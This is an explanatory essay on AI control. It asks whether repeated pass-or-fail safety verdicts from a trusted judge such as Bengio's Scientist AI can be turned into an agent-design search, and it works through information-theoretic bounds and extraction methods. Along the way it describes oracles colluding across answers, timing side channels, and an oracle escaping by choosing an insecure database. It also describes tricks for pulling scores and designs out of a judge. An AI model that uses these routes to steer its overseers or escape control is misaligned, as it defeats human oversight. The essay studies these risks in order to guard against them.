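# Can many yes-or-no safety checks add up to a way of designing AI agents?

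## Pass-or-fail safety checks on AI agent designs

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, with little human direction. Developers mostly test agents after building them, but a pass-or-fail safety check on the design comes earlier. Someone gives a description of the agent to a trusted system, which returns only "pass" or "fail". Such a short answer is appealing because it seems to reveal almost nothing. If a trusted AI wrote a whole agent on request, people would have to trust thousands of lines of code that they could not fully check, and anyone who obtained the code would have the agent. A single pass or fail carries very little of either risk, but a person can ask for more than one check.

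Suppose a team wants an agent to run a chemistry laboratory. Its first design has open internet access and plans a month ahead, and it fails the safety check. The team suspects the internet access and removes it, but the design fails again. The team then cuts the planning period from a month to a day, and the design passes. It still passes when the team restores the internet access and keeps the one-day planning. After four answers without explanations, the team has a passing design and a decent guess that the longer planning period was the problem. Next it doubles the training budget and checks whether the design still passes. After forty rounds, the team may have a much more capable agent than the one it started with. The dispute is over how much of that agent came from the forty answers.

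An agent design is the full description of an agent (its code, training method and settings). A computer stores this description as a file, so it can be treated as a long string of zeros and ones. The design space is the set of all designs under consideration. The judge is the trusted system, a verdict is a pass or fail from the judge, and the proposer is whoever supplies the candidate designs. A human proposer like the chemistry team might manage forty questions in a month, while another AI might manage forty thousand in a night.

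### A judge built from Scientist AI

No judge this trustworthy exists yet. The most developed proposal for something close to one is Scientist AI, from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains the world, estimates how probable statements are, and has no goals of its own. The paper suggests three uses for it: speeding up science, checking other AI agents' actions before they take effect (a "guardrail"), and helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. As of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and use them first as a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

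*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts in detail. The central part is the Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of y given x. The statement can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, but it must be either true or false, so "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies but "Hello!" does not.

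The Predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, which is found by starting with a broad spread of belief over possible explanations of the world and updating it on a fixed set of data. Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The dataset records most text as a claim that somebody made, so the Predictor learns that a person made the claim, which gives it no incentive to make such claims itself. The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens in the world after the prediction is released. This matters when the Predictor judges agent designs, because a one-word answer is useful only if no part of the system has an incentive to distort it.

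Ordinary code around the Predictor turns its probability into a verdict. A team might submit the statement "An agent built to this design would cause serious harm within a year of release", with the design attached as context. If the Predictor returns 0.002 and the code's threshold is 0.001, the code prints "fail" and the team never sees the number. Bengio and his co-authors describe thresholds for actions and for releasing answers, so applying one to a whole design extends their idea a little, but the mechanism is the same.

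A design can fail such a judge without being dangerous. In the 2025 version, the guardrail considers every plausible reading of a safety rule and estimates the chance that an output violates at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues would also tighten the threshold wherever the estimate of harm is uncertain. The team therefore can't tell from a fail alone whether the agent would do damage, one reading of the rule forbids it, or the Predictor just had too little computing power to be sure.

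The surrounding code also has a way of declining to answer, which is abstention. Before any answer goes out, the code checks the answer itself for harm. The designers specify a harmful event H in advance, and the code compares the predicted chance of H if the answer q goes out with the predicted chance if the system stays silent, in the current context c:

$$\text{added risk} = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{stay silent})$$

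Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the code counts a negative result as zero. If the added risk reaches a set threshold α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. Subtracting the silent case leaves only the danger that the answer adds. The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which seems reasonable for an agent that exists only in theory.

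In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user submits the statement that by doing X, Y and Z they will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to an event its designers have marked as harmful. That is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets "noprediction". LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm if the answer is withheld. If it were 1%, the added risk would be the difference between logits of about −0.85 and −4.60, or 3.75, which means releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

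Abstaining can reveal information about the answer being withheld. The added risk depends on q, the answer the system was about to give, and telling a would-be poisoner that a recipe has a 55% chance of working is presumably more dangerous than telling them it has almost no chance. So a user who gets "noprediction" for one recipe and a tiny probability for another can tell that the first is more worth pursuing. To prevent this, the system would have to abstain on every question about toxin recipes, including recipes that almost certainly wouldn't work. The same problem and remedy apply to questions about agent designs.

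Any algorithm that checks whether agents are safe must mislabel at least one agent or leave at least one unlabeled. Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved this in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* by showing how to construct an agent that runs the algorithm on its own description and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. Strict limits on an agent's memory and running time, and on what counts as dangerous, make the problem solvable in principle, though still intractable in general.

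### Design work in the proposal, and its stated limits

Bengio and his collaborators want Scientist AI to help check agent designs. The last application listed in their 2025 paper is helping human scientists work out whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They think it is crucial to use a trustworthy system for this, because an untrusted agent might propose code with back doors that people cannot detect. They add that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend against a rogue one.

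One pass-or-fail check on one design helps a little in answering whether safe AI agents can be designed, but hardly at all in answering how to design them. An answer to the second question would be a design, or at least a recipe for one, and running many such checks is an obvious way to try to find it.

The same paper suggests that the system evaluate an agent's policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) during training. The system would also propose safe modifications, generate artificial stress tests and flag dangerous edge cases. This would give the designer much more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. A proposed modification is already a piece of design work, so it clearly helps the designer. A pass-or-fail judge leaves out all these extra outputs to limit the information it releases. Training changes an agent in many small steps, so a check during training is likely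 to be repeated, with adjustments in between, as in the chemistry team's procedure but with an optimisation algorithm in place of the team.

Bengio and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss memory. Their system starts afresh with every query, and identical queries get identical results. They note that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, which they aim to avoid for safety reasons. The chemistry team does something similar. Its judge has no memory, but the team keeps a notebook of verdicts that determines the next question. If the proposer is a group of people, the loop adds no new agent. If the proposer is a program that picks the next design by a fixed rule and runs all night, the program and the judge together look a lot like an agent.

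The 2026 paper permits such arrangements in principle. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to sit in explicit code around the Predictor, where people can audit it. Their theorem, however, covers only the Predictor. It limits the probability that training produces a Predictor whose own errors line up to cause a specified harm, given assumptions about how rare such Predictors are and how training selects among them. They leave out misuse of an honest Predictor, adversarial queries (questions crafted to exploit a weakness), and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. A proposer who wants a dangerous agent is misusing the Predictor, one who hunts for designs that wrongly pass is sending adversarial queries, and an automated proposer is, or is part of, an agent built on top. So even if the theorem is true, it doesn't answer the question about repeated verdicts.

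In the 2026 paper, the threshold α applies to each answer separately, while a different threshold covers the added risk over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues point out that many answers, each acceptable alone, could in principle combine into a larger effect. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that the total stays within bounds, so anyone who deploys the system must check or assume that it does. Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a total risk allowance among the answers but leave the details to future work. The code could give the Predictor a history of past questions as part of the context c, but the Predictor has no memory of its own, so somebody has to keep that history, which makes it awkward to cap a questioner's total.

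In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system and write that access will need to be restricted and regulated. They are more hopeful about a public version with two constraints. Users could query it only in the form that the training data reserves for known facts, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to synthesise LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with others likely to cause significant harm.

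Taken literally, a ban on questions about the behaviour of agents also rules out asking whether an agent design is safe. The public would then have no access to a design judge, and the proposers to worry about would be those with special access, presumably AI companies, research institutes and governments. Casual misuse would be less likely, but the remaining users would be the ones with the skill and computing power to get the most out of a long series of verdicts.

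### Bits, transcripts and three kinds of question

Most of the terms for measuring how much a series of verdicts reveals come from the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 8. If the player asks whether it is above 4 and is told no, asks whether it is above 2 and is told yes, and asks whether it is 3 and is told no, then the number is 4.

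A bit is a choice between two possibilities, 0 or 1, so each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit. The full record of answers, here no-yes-no, is called the transcript. The guesser asked about 2 only because the first answer was no, and would have asked about 6 after a yes. Choosing each question based on the earlier answers is called adaptive questioning. Three answers allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different transcripts, just enough to tell eight numbers apart, and twenty answers allow 2^20, or 1,048,576.

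If a judge can abstain as well as pass or fail a design, each response can carry up to about 1.58 bits instead of 1, and twenty responses allow about 3.5 billion possible transcripts. If the code released the Predictor's probability, each response could carry as many bits as the number has binary digits. Reducing the probability to pass or fail therefore limits the information released much more than LawZero's own design does, since that design releases the probability unless it abstains.

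To play twenty questions well, a guesser must be able to ask about groups. A guesser who can only ask about one number at a time, such as "Is it 1?" or "Is it 2?", can need seven questions for eight numbers and has almost no chance of winning with a million. The same holds for agent designs, so much of the dispute is about which questions the judge accepts.

In a toy example where every design is three bits long, there are eight possible designs, and only 101 and 110 pass.

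A single-design question is about one particular design, such as "Does 011 pass?" Here the verdict is fail, which by itself eliminates one design out of eight. The proposer may be able to infer more, because similar designs often share a fault. The chemistry team relied on this when it guessed that the planning period was to blame. How much a proposer can infer this way depends on how regular the design space is, which can't be determined by counting bits.

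A comparison question covers two designs, as in "Is 011 safer than 000?" Both of these designs fail, so asking about each one separately would return the same verdict twice and give the proposer no hint about what to try next. With comparisons, a proposer can start with a bad design, keep the safer of two variants, and repeat. The Predictor's raw probabilities would provide comparisons with no extra work, since 0.3 and 0.02 are both failures but clearly not equally bad.

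An existence question is about a whole group of designs. One example is "Does any design that begins with 0 pass?" The answer is no, which eliminates four designs at once without the proposer having to write any of them down. It is like asking "Is it above 4?" in the number game.

Scientist AI queries can include comparison and existence questions, because both can be put as true-or-false statements and the Predictor accepts any such statement up to a length limit. It is much less clear whether the Predictor could answer them well, especially existence questions. If a proposer fixes the beginning of a design and leaves just 1,000 bits open, the question covers about 10^301 possible designs, too many for any computer to examine one at a time. An honest Predictor might often return a middling probability, which a cautious threshold would turn into a fail or an abstention. To answer such questions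 reliably, a judge would need a good idea of where the safe designs lie in the design space, so the designing may already have happened inside the judge.

There are three positions on whether many pass-or-fail checks can amount to a way of designing agents. The first is that the answers reveal little, because each verdict carries at most one bit and describing a capable agent takes a great many. The second is that the answers can together guide a search, because a proposer who chooses each question well can use the verdicts to reach designs, including more capable ones, that they would not have found alone. The third is that the proposer still has to invent the designs, because the judge only assesses the ones it is given.

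## The case that a yes-or-no answer gives away very little

People worried about talking to a very capable AI long before anyone proposed a judge for agent designs. Its answers might trick them into giving it more power, and a long answer leaves a lot of room for tricks. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, posting on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2010), considered an early remedy. Even a valid mathematical proof from a hostile AI could contain an encoded threat, so he imagined a filter that checks the proof and tells people only whether the AI succeeded. The AI can then send only one bit, and people can think through both possible messages in advance.

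### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea into a design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of the messages it could send would get it released. A low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list that people have already cleared of such messages. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages. In the most extreme version, the oracle gets one question and can answer only yes or no.

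This protection doesn't depend on understanding the oracle's motives, because even an oracle that is very good at manipulating people can influence them only by answering "yes" or "no".

A pass-or-fail judge is a low-bandwidth oracle with two allowed answers, but the guarantee covers only one question, and a design team will ask many. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about its reward for the next answer. An oracle that planned further ahead might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but want an answer with 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message,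 and both gain if it works. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to verify and reward each answer before asking the next question.

A design judge would struggle to meet that condition. A verdict on whether an agent would cause serious harm within a year of release can't be checked for at least a year, and a verdict against a design can't be checked at all, because that design is never released. At a year per answer, the chemistry team's forty questions would take forty years. If its training works as intended, Scientist AI avoids the problem in a different way, because the Predictor never gets a reward for what happens after it answers.

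### Steering and extraction

People may worry about the information in a judge's answers for either of two reasons. An untrustworthy judge might use its verdicts to steer the people asking, or the people asking might extract knowledge from an honest judge and misuse it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises both concerns about oracles in general. It says that isolating a misaligned oracle doesn't guarantee much safety, and that access to any oracle is a potentially powerful resource.

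Counting bits addresses both worries because the resulting limit doesn't depend on the judge's motives. Suppose the chemistry team follows a fixed procedure for choosing its next design. Four yes-or-no verdicts can form 16 different sequences, so the team can reach at most 16 different outcomes. That limit holds whether a dishonest judge picks the outcome that suits it or an honest judge's knowledge determines the outcome.

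### The counting bound

If there are few possible transcripts, the verdicts can raise the chance of any particular outcome only by a limited amount. The proof comes from a statistics paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), about analysts who keep testing new ideas on the same data until something looks true by luck. It shows that keeping the answers an analyst sees to a few bits limits how misleading the results can be. The same argument applies when someone asks questions about anything hidden. Here, the proposer is asking about the judge's knowledge of which designs pass.

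Suppose we pick an outcome to worry about, such as the team ending up with an agent that can break into hospital networks. We then disconnect the judge and give the team a made-up transcript, such as fail-fail-pass-fail. The team treats these verdicts as real and follows its usual procedure. Since the verdicts have no connection with the truth, the team can succeed only through its own knowledge and luck. Let b be the highest chance of success that any made-up transcript gives it.

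Now reconnect the judge. After k verdicts, the real transcript is one of at most 2^k. If the team succeeds, then the real transcript is some particular y, and following y leads to success. For any single y, the chance of both things happening is no more than the chance that following y leads to success, which is at most b. Adding this up over all the transcripts gives

$$P(\text{success}) \;\le\; \sum_{y} P(\text{following } y \text{ leads to success}) \;\le\; 2^k \, b$$

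The same result follows from replacing the judge with a coin. Over k questions, the coin flips all match the judge's verdicts with probability 1/2^k, and when they do, the team gets the same outcome it would have reached with the judge. So the team's chance of success with the coin is at least 1/2^k times its chance with the judge. If ten verdicts made success nearly certain, ten coin flips would bring success at least about once in a thousand tries.

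Suppose b is one in a billion. With ten verdicts, the team's chance of success is at most about one in a million, and with twenty it is at most about one in a thousand. The limit is 54% with 29 verdicts and 107% with 30, at which point counting no longer limits the chance of success, though the team could still fail. If the judge can also abstain, there are 3^k possible transcripts, and the limit passes 100% at 19 questions.

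The chemistry team asked forty questions, so b would have to be about one in a quadrillion to keep the team's chance of a bad outcome below one in a thousand.

Some outcomes are far less likely than that. Suppose the proposer needs one exact file of a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits, and has no idea what is in it. Then b is 1 divided by 2^8,000,000,000, and the proposer needs nearly 8 billion verdicts to have a real chance. An AI that asks forty thousand questions a night would take about 550 years to get them. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) uses similar accounting to prove how many answers any procedure needs to identify a hidden random string when each answer carries a limited amount of useful information.

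This argument is strongest for large files, since nobody is going to copy one out of a judge one verdict at a time. But a gigabyte is a reasonable size for an agent only if the file includes the numbers that a model learns in training. The code, training method and settings might fit in a megabyte, which would take 200 nights to copy at the same rate, rather than 550 years.

More importantly, a proposer hardly ever needs one exact file. Many different designs would work, and much of what goes into them is public. If a good team has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding without help, then after ten verdicts the bound no longer rules anything out. The counting argument therefore gives strong protection to secrets that only the judge knows, but very little against a team that was already close to succeeding.

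### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many statistical guarantees fail when people choose their questions based on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). If an analyst decides what to measure before seeing a sample, the sample average will very probably be close to the true average. That guarantee may not hold if the analyst looks at the sample first, because they can then pick a quantity for which the sample happens to be misleading.

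The counting bound avoids this problem by allowing for every path in advance. The team's procedure is a tree whose root is the first design. One branch follows a pass and another follows a fail, and each leads to the next design the team would try. For twenty verdicts, the tree contains 1,048,575 possible questions and 1,048,576 possible endings. The team will ask only twenty of those questions, but the bound counts all the endings, including those on paths the team never takes.

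This makes the bound much looser than it would be for a fixed list. If the team wrote down twenty final designs in advance, each with a one in a billion chance of being the dangerous agent, the chance that the list included that agent would be at most one in 50 million. If the team instead chose one final design based on twenty verdicts, the limit would be one in a thousand, about 52,000 times higher.

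The bound is the same however well the questions are chosen. It applies equally to a team that fixed its twenty questions beforehand and used the verdicts only to choose its final design, and to a team that used all twenty on hopeless designs. It doesn't show how much a team could actually learn from twenty well-chosen questions, such as whether any design in a whole group passes.

### Average leaks and worst-case leaks

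The usual measure of a leak is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between k verdicts and the judge's knowledge is never more than k bits. Dwork and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, max-information, which looks at the worst case. It is the smallest number m for which

$$P(x \mid y) \;\le\; 2^m \, P(x)$$

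holds for every possible secret x and every possible transcript y. In words, no transcript makes any secret more than 2^m times as probable as it was before.

Mutual information and max-information can differ greatly. For example, a guesser might ask whether a secret number between 1 and 1,048,576 is 7. The answer is almost certain to be no, from which the guesser learns almost nothing, and the mutual information is about 0.00002 bits. But if the answer is yes, the probability of 7 rises from about one in a million to certainty. That is a factor of 2^20, so the max-information of the answer is 20 bits.

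A small average leak therefore gives little assurance, because the judge could reveal nothing most of the time and everything occasionally. Dwork and colleagues show that if we know only that the leak averages m bits, the chance of the bad outcome could be as high as m / (2 log₂(1/b)). For 20 bits and a b of one in a billion, that is one in three. The counting bound for twenty verdicts gives one in a thousand, because it also uses the number of possible transcripts.

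To make max-information usable for short answers, Dwork and colleagues let it ignore exceptions, as long as their total probability is no more than some small β. With that allowance, k verdicts have a max-information of at most k + log₂(1/β) bits. Twenty verdicts come to about 40 bits if β is one in a million. This gives a slightly weaker limit than counting transcripts directly, but it can also handle answers that are long and blurred with random noise, and a mixture of the two. (Either way the bill is smaller when one of the two verdicts is rare, since a list of a few exceptions takes less space to write down.)

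The bits of max-information for successive answers add up, as do the exceptions, even when each question depends on the answers before it. Nothing anyone does with the transcript afterwards can increase the total. If the team gave its forty verdicts to the most powerful AI in the world, they would contain no more information about the judge's knowledge than before. The AI might already know a lot about agent design, but that knowledge belongs in b because it didn't come from the transcript.

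### Limiting the leak from longer answers

Researchers have since obtained a similarly small limit for answers much longer than a bit. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with several AI models, an unknown minority of which may be malicious. Their procedure picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and checks how likely each model was to write that answer. If all the models were about equally likely to write it, the procedure outputs the answer. If one model was much more likely to write it than the others, the procedure probably rejects it and tries again. After R failed attempts, the procedure abstains.

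Kalai and colleagues proved that malicious models have little influence on the result. Their influence amounts to choosing which of R answers written by the trustworthy models gets released, or that none does. That is a choice among R + 1 options, or log₂(R + 1) bits, however long the answer is.

In a test on pictures, one of three image sources hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every picture it produced. The pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. With R set to 4, which limits the influence to about 2.3 bits, the procedure never released a picture with a hidden number in thirty prompts, and it never abstained.

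The method suits verdicts because two honest models can easily agree on "pass", whereas they rarely write the same long text, which makes the procedure abstain a lot. But it is also less useful for verdicts, since a single verdict can't hide a credit card number anyway. The method deals only with steering, so whatever the trustworthy models would have revealed to a user still gets out, and Kalai and colleagues note that leakage can build up over repeated calls.

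### The cost of asking for proof

Anyone who distrusts the judge may want it to prove its verdicts, but a proof is longer than one bit and so can reveal more. Cryptographers' ideal is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can produce such proofs for claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or a person's judgement.

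The hard case in Chiesa and colleagues' work is a huge table in which each row is a possible molecule and each column a test. The claim to be proved is that some molecule passes every test. The checker must name a molecule to ask the laboratory about it. Chiesa and colleagues show that if the results are random, any procedure that reliably catches false claims must sometimes give the checker a molecule that passes. If the rows are agent designs, the claim is a yes to the question of whether any design passes every test, and proving it may mean handing over a design that does.

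The problem can be avoided if the laboratory digitally signs its results, since Chiesa and colleagues show that zero-knowledge proofs then become possible under a standard cryptographic assumption. Without something like that, the two worries conflict, because people who fear a dishonest judge will want more than one bit from it, while those who fear a dishonest user will want it to give only one. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would still give the user the verdict, so it would not slow the build-up of information over forty questions.

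### When one bit is enough

The counting bound limits the amount of information, but even a small amount can do a great deal of harm. The blog post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) illustrates this with locks. Somebody who knows a bank password, the combination to a safe or the nuclear codes can have effects out of proportion to the few bits they know. In the post's toy world, whenever the first part of a person's action matches a secret key, a rule copies the rest of the action into the world, however long it is.

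A small amount of information can help someone a great deal only if they already know how to use it. A commenter under *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* gives the example of stealing a rich player's account in an online game. The login details are short, but they are useful only to a thief who already knows how the game works.

Agent designs can be like this too. Suppose a team has two finished designs for an agent that attacks computer networks, and knows that one works and the other crashes. If only the harmless one passes the safety check, the team can identify the working attack agent from a single verdict, because it already had all the other information it needed. The bound still holds, but it is useless here because the team could have picked the right design half the time without the check, so b is one half, and twice one half is 1.

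People argued about a very similar case in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), which proposes a way to get useful designs from an oracle that may be hostile. The user accepts only a random fraction, 1/m, of all possible outputs, and the oracle can't predict which ones before it gets the question. If a trillion outputs would do the job, a thousand of those are traps, and m is 100 million, then about ten thousand good outputs are accepted, and the chance that any trap is accepted is at most one in 100,000. The method works only if traps are very rare among the outputs that would do the job. Fischer thinks they are, because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise.

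A commenter called Lucius pointed out that the oracle can still choose whether to answer, so it has one bit per question with which to influence the world. Lucius wrote, "Can you conquer the world in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less? Maybe." A kilobyte is about 8,000 answers, or a few hours' work for an automated proposer. Lucius added that the timing of an answer can also carry information, unless every answer arrives after the same delay. If a user can tell a thousand different delays apart, each yes-or-no answer carries about eleven bits.

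Fischer agreed, and thought it could be considerably worse than a kilobyte if the oracle tricked people into asking more questions or loosening the filter. But he argued that people could build several oracles and compare them. Each oracle would then have to predict which questions people could answer by other means, including with the help of the other oracles, to withhold answers undetected. People could scrap or retrain any oracle they caught withholding answers.

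The writer gwern went further and described how a single bit might let an oracle escape. Somebody asks the oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two popular products would work equally well, but one comes with a default password that users often forget to change. The oracle picks that one every time. Nobody notices anything odd in the plan, and within hours of its launch strangers have found the open database and copied the oracle out of it.

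A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* objected that this oracle has far more than one bit of influence. If the filter leaves two outputs, the oracle can choose between two complete plans picked at random, but it can't set the one crucial detail as it likes. The objection is right, but it matters less than it seems to. If half of all workable plans use the insecure database, a choice between two random plans raises the chance of a leak from 50% to 75%. If only one plan in a million has the flaw, the same choice raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million. Both results are within the counting bound, under which one bit can at most double b.

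So the two sides could accept all the mathematics and still disagree about b. Gwern thinks b is large because computer systems are normally insecure. On that view, even a neutral oracle is dangerous. Fischer replied that ordinary security holes are a different and easier problem than a superintelligent adversary, and that nobody should run the plan on the machine that holds the oracle or connect that machine to the internet. He also limits his method to modest goals. Another commenter doubted that traps could be rare for any goal ambitious enough to matter, arguing that most plans for such goals involve building technology that could take over the world.

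For a design judge, b is the chance that the proposer would have reached a dangerous agent even if the verdicts had been made up. It depends on how common such agents are among the designs a skilled team would try anyway, and on how much the team knows before its first question. It is probably tiny for a chemistry team that knows little about AI, but may not be tiny for a leading AI company.

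## The case that many yes-or-no answers add up to a search

The counting bound limits how much a proposer can gain from a series of verdicts, but it doesn't show that a proposer can reach that limit. The case for search is that a proposer who asks the right questions can come close to it and end up with a design they could not have written alone. Several methods do this, and they differ in what the judge must answer and how regular the design space must be.

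### Reading out a design bit by bit

The most direct method uses existence questions. In a small example, only 1011, 1101 and 1110 pass out of the 16 possible four-bit designs. The proposer knows that at least one design passes, but not which. It first asks whether any passing design begins with 0. The answer is no, so it writes down 1 as the first bit and then asks whether any passing design begins with 10.

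| Question | Verdict | Bits found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does any design that begins with 0 pass? | no | 1 |
| Does any design that begins with 10 pass? | yes | 10 |
| Does any design that begins with 100 pass? | no | 101 |
| Does 1010 pass? | no | 1011 |

The proposer now has 1011, which passes, although the only complete design it asked about was 1010, which fails. Replacing each no in the transcript (no-yes-no-no) with 1 and each yes with 0 gives 1011. The four verdicts supplied four bits, the most the counting bound allows.

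A proposer that wasn't sure any design passes would first have to ask whether one does. Otherwise, four noes in a row would lead it to 1111 even if 1111 fails.

Each question has to include the bits already found, so that all the answers are about the same design. If the proposer asked about each of the four bits separately, it would learn that no passing design has a 0 in first place, but that some passing design has a 0 in second place, some in third and some in fourth. Combining those answers gives 1000, which fails because each yes was about a different design.

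With four bits the saving is small, since someone who tried the 16 designs one at a time could see 13 failures before the first pass. With 1,000 bits, the readout takes 1,000 existence questions, while trying the designs one at a time could take 2^1000 questions, or about 10^301, if only one design passes. An automated proposer that asks forty thousand questions in a ten-hour night would finish the readout in 15 minutes, but it would never get through all the designs one at a time.

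Complexity theorists, who study how much computation it takes to solve problems, call this a search-to-decision reduction. In a decision problem, the task is to determine whether a solution exists, and in a search problem, it is to find one. The standard example is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Suppose a machine can determine only whether some choice of values makes a formula true. If such a choice exists, we can find it one variable at a time. We set the first variable to true, simplify the formula, and run the machine on the result. If the answer is yes, we keep the value, and if it is no, we switch the variable to false. We then do the same for the next variable, so a formula with 1,000 variables takes 1,000 answers. The method works because each step leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, which the machine can also handle.

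Learning that a safe agent design exists would help very little with building one, but a judge that could tell whether any given group of designs contains a safe one would let someone find a complete design. Factoring is similar. A computer can tell within seconds that a 600-digit number has factors, but finding them is far harder. Someone who could ask "Does it have a factor below this number?" for any number they liked would find one in about a thousand questions, by halving the range each time.

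In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more playful version. His genie can answer a question only by pointing, in at most 1,000 characters, to evidence that any competent person could check. Aaronson notes that a genie who only said "hotter" or "colder" as someone searched for the answer would be more or less equivalent, because of binary search. With about 100 characters to choose from, fewer than 7,000 yes-or-no answers can identify any text of 1,000 characters.

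A readout returns the first passing design in numerical order, which is why it produced 1011 and not 1101. Among real agent designs, the first to pass might well be a program that starts up and does nothing, since doing nothing is safe. A proposer who wants a useful agent could add a requirement to the question, such as "Does any design that begins with 1011 pass and also run a chemistry laboratory without help?" A judge that deals only with safety would refuse to answer that question. The proposer could instead write most of the design and use the verdicts to determine the rest, as the chemistry team might do by fixing the code and leaving 1,000 bits of settings open.

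Long readouts also need a very reliable judge. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of 1,000 right answers in a row is about one in 23,000. At 99.9%, it is about 37%. A wrong no may do no harm, because the other half of the designs may also contain one that passes. A wrong yes is worse, since it leads the proposer into a group where nothing passes. The proposer can often catch this by asking about both halves at every step and going back if both answers are no.

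### Recovering a score from pass or fail

A judge built from Scientist AI reaches each verdict by comparing a probability with a threshold. If the proposer can move the threshold, it can recover the probability. Say the Predictor puts a design's chance of causing serious harm at 0.3. The design passes at a threshold of 0.5, so the probability must be below 0.5. It fails at 0.25 and passes at 0.375 and 0.3125, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each verdict halves the range, so ten verdicts narrow it to a width of 1/1,024.

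Even if the threshold is fixed, the proposer may be able to narrow down the probability by changing the design. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.001, and the proposer adds a few lines of code that make the agent draw a random number when it first starts and switch itself off for good in 499 cases out of 500. That cuts the probability from 0.3 to 0.0006 and the design passes, so the proposer learns that the original probability is below 0.5. If the agent instead switches itself off in 249 cases out of 250, the probability is 0.0012 and the design fails, so the proposer learns that the original is at least 0.25.

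Each of these is an ordinary question about a single design. A judge could reasonably assume that somebody would soon remove such a lottery, and fail every design that contains one. Scientist AI's guardrail might do this anyway, because it considers every plausible reading of a safety rule. But the judge's builders would have to anticipate this trick and others like it.

The Predictor's own query language makes the search easier in two ways. Bengio and colleagues want it to handle statements of the form "the probability of y given x is below b", because these give people confidence intervals. A proposer could move the threshold by changing b. The language also has a separate statement for each binary digit of every answer the system releases. Ten questions about the first ten digits would give the same precision as ten moves of the threshold.

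With a score, the proposer can move towards safer designs one step at a time. If the chemistry team has 20 numerical settings, changing each one slightly up or down gives 40 variants of the current design. The team sets the threshold at the current design's score, so one verdict per variant shows which variants are safer. It then moves to one of these and measures the new score with ten more verdicts. Each round takes 50 verdicts, so ten rounds take 500.

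The search can stall at a design that is safer than all its neighbours but far from the safest. It also follows the judge's score, including any mistakes in it. And it selects for safety alone unless the judge will also score statements about capability, such as "An agent built to this design would solve half of these chemistry problems."

### Searching with comparisons

A search can find improvements without using scores. An optician fitting glasses asks only whether each new lens is better or worse, and still arrives at a good prescription. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) worked out how well this kind of search can perform when each answer is a single bit and some answers are wrong.

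The method picks one setting at random, finds the best value for it while holding the others fixed, and then picks another. A setting might be how many times a day an agent asks a person for approval. If it asks too rarely, nobody catches its mistakes, and if it asks too often, people stop reading the requests. Suppose the safest number is 24 and the proposer starts with a range of 0 to 80. It first compares 20 with 40. Since 20 is safer, the safest number must be below 40. It then compares 20 with 10 and with 30. Since 20 is safer than both, the safest number lies between 10 and 30, so three comparisons have cut the width of the range from 80 to 20.

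Narrowing one setting to a thousandth of its range takes about ten halvings, or about 20 comparisons at two per halving. A pass through 20 settings takes about 400 comparisons, and the proposer may need many passes if the settings affect one another.

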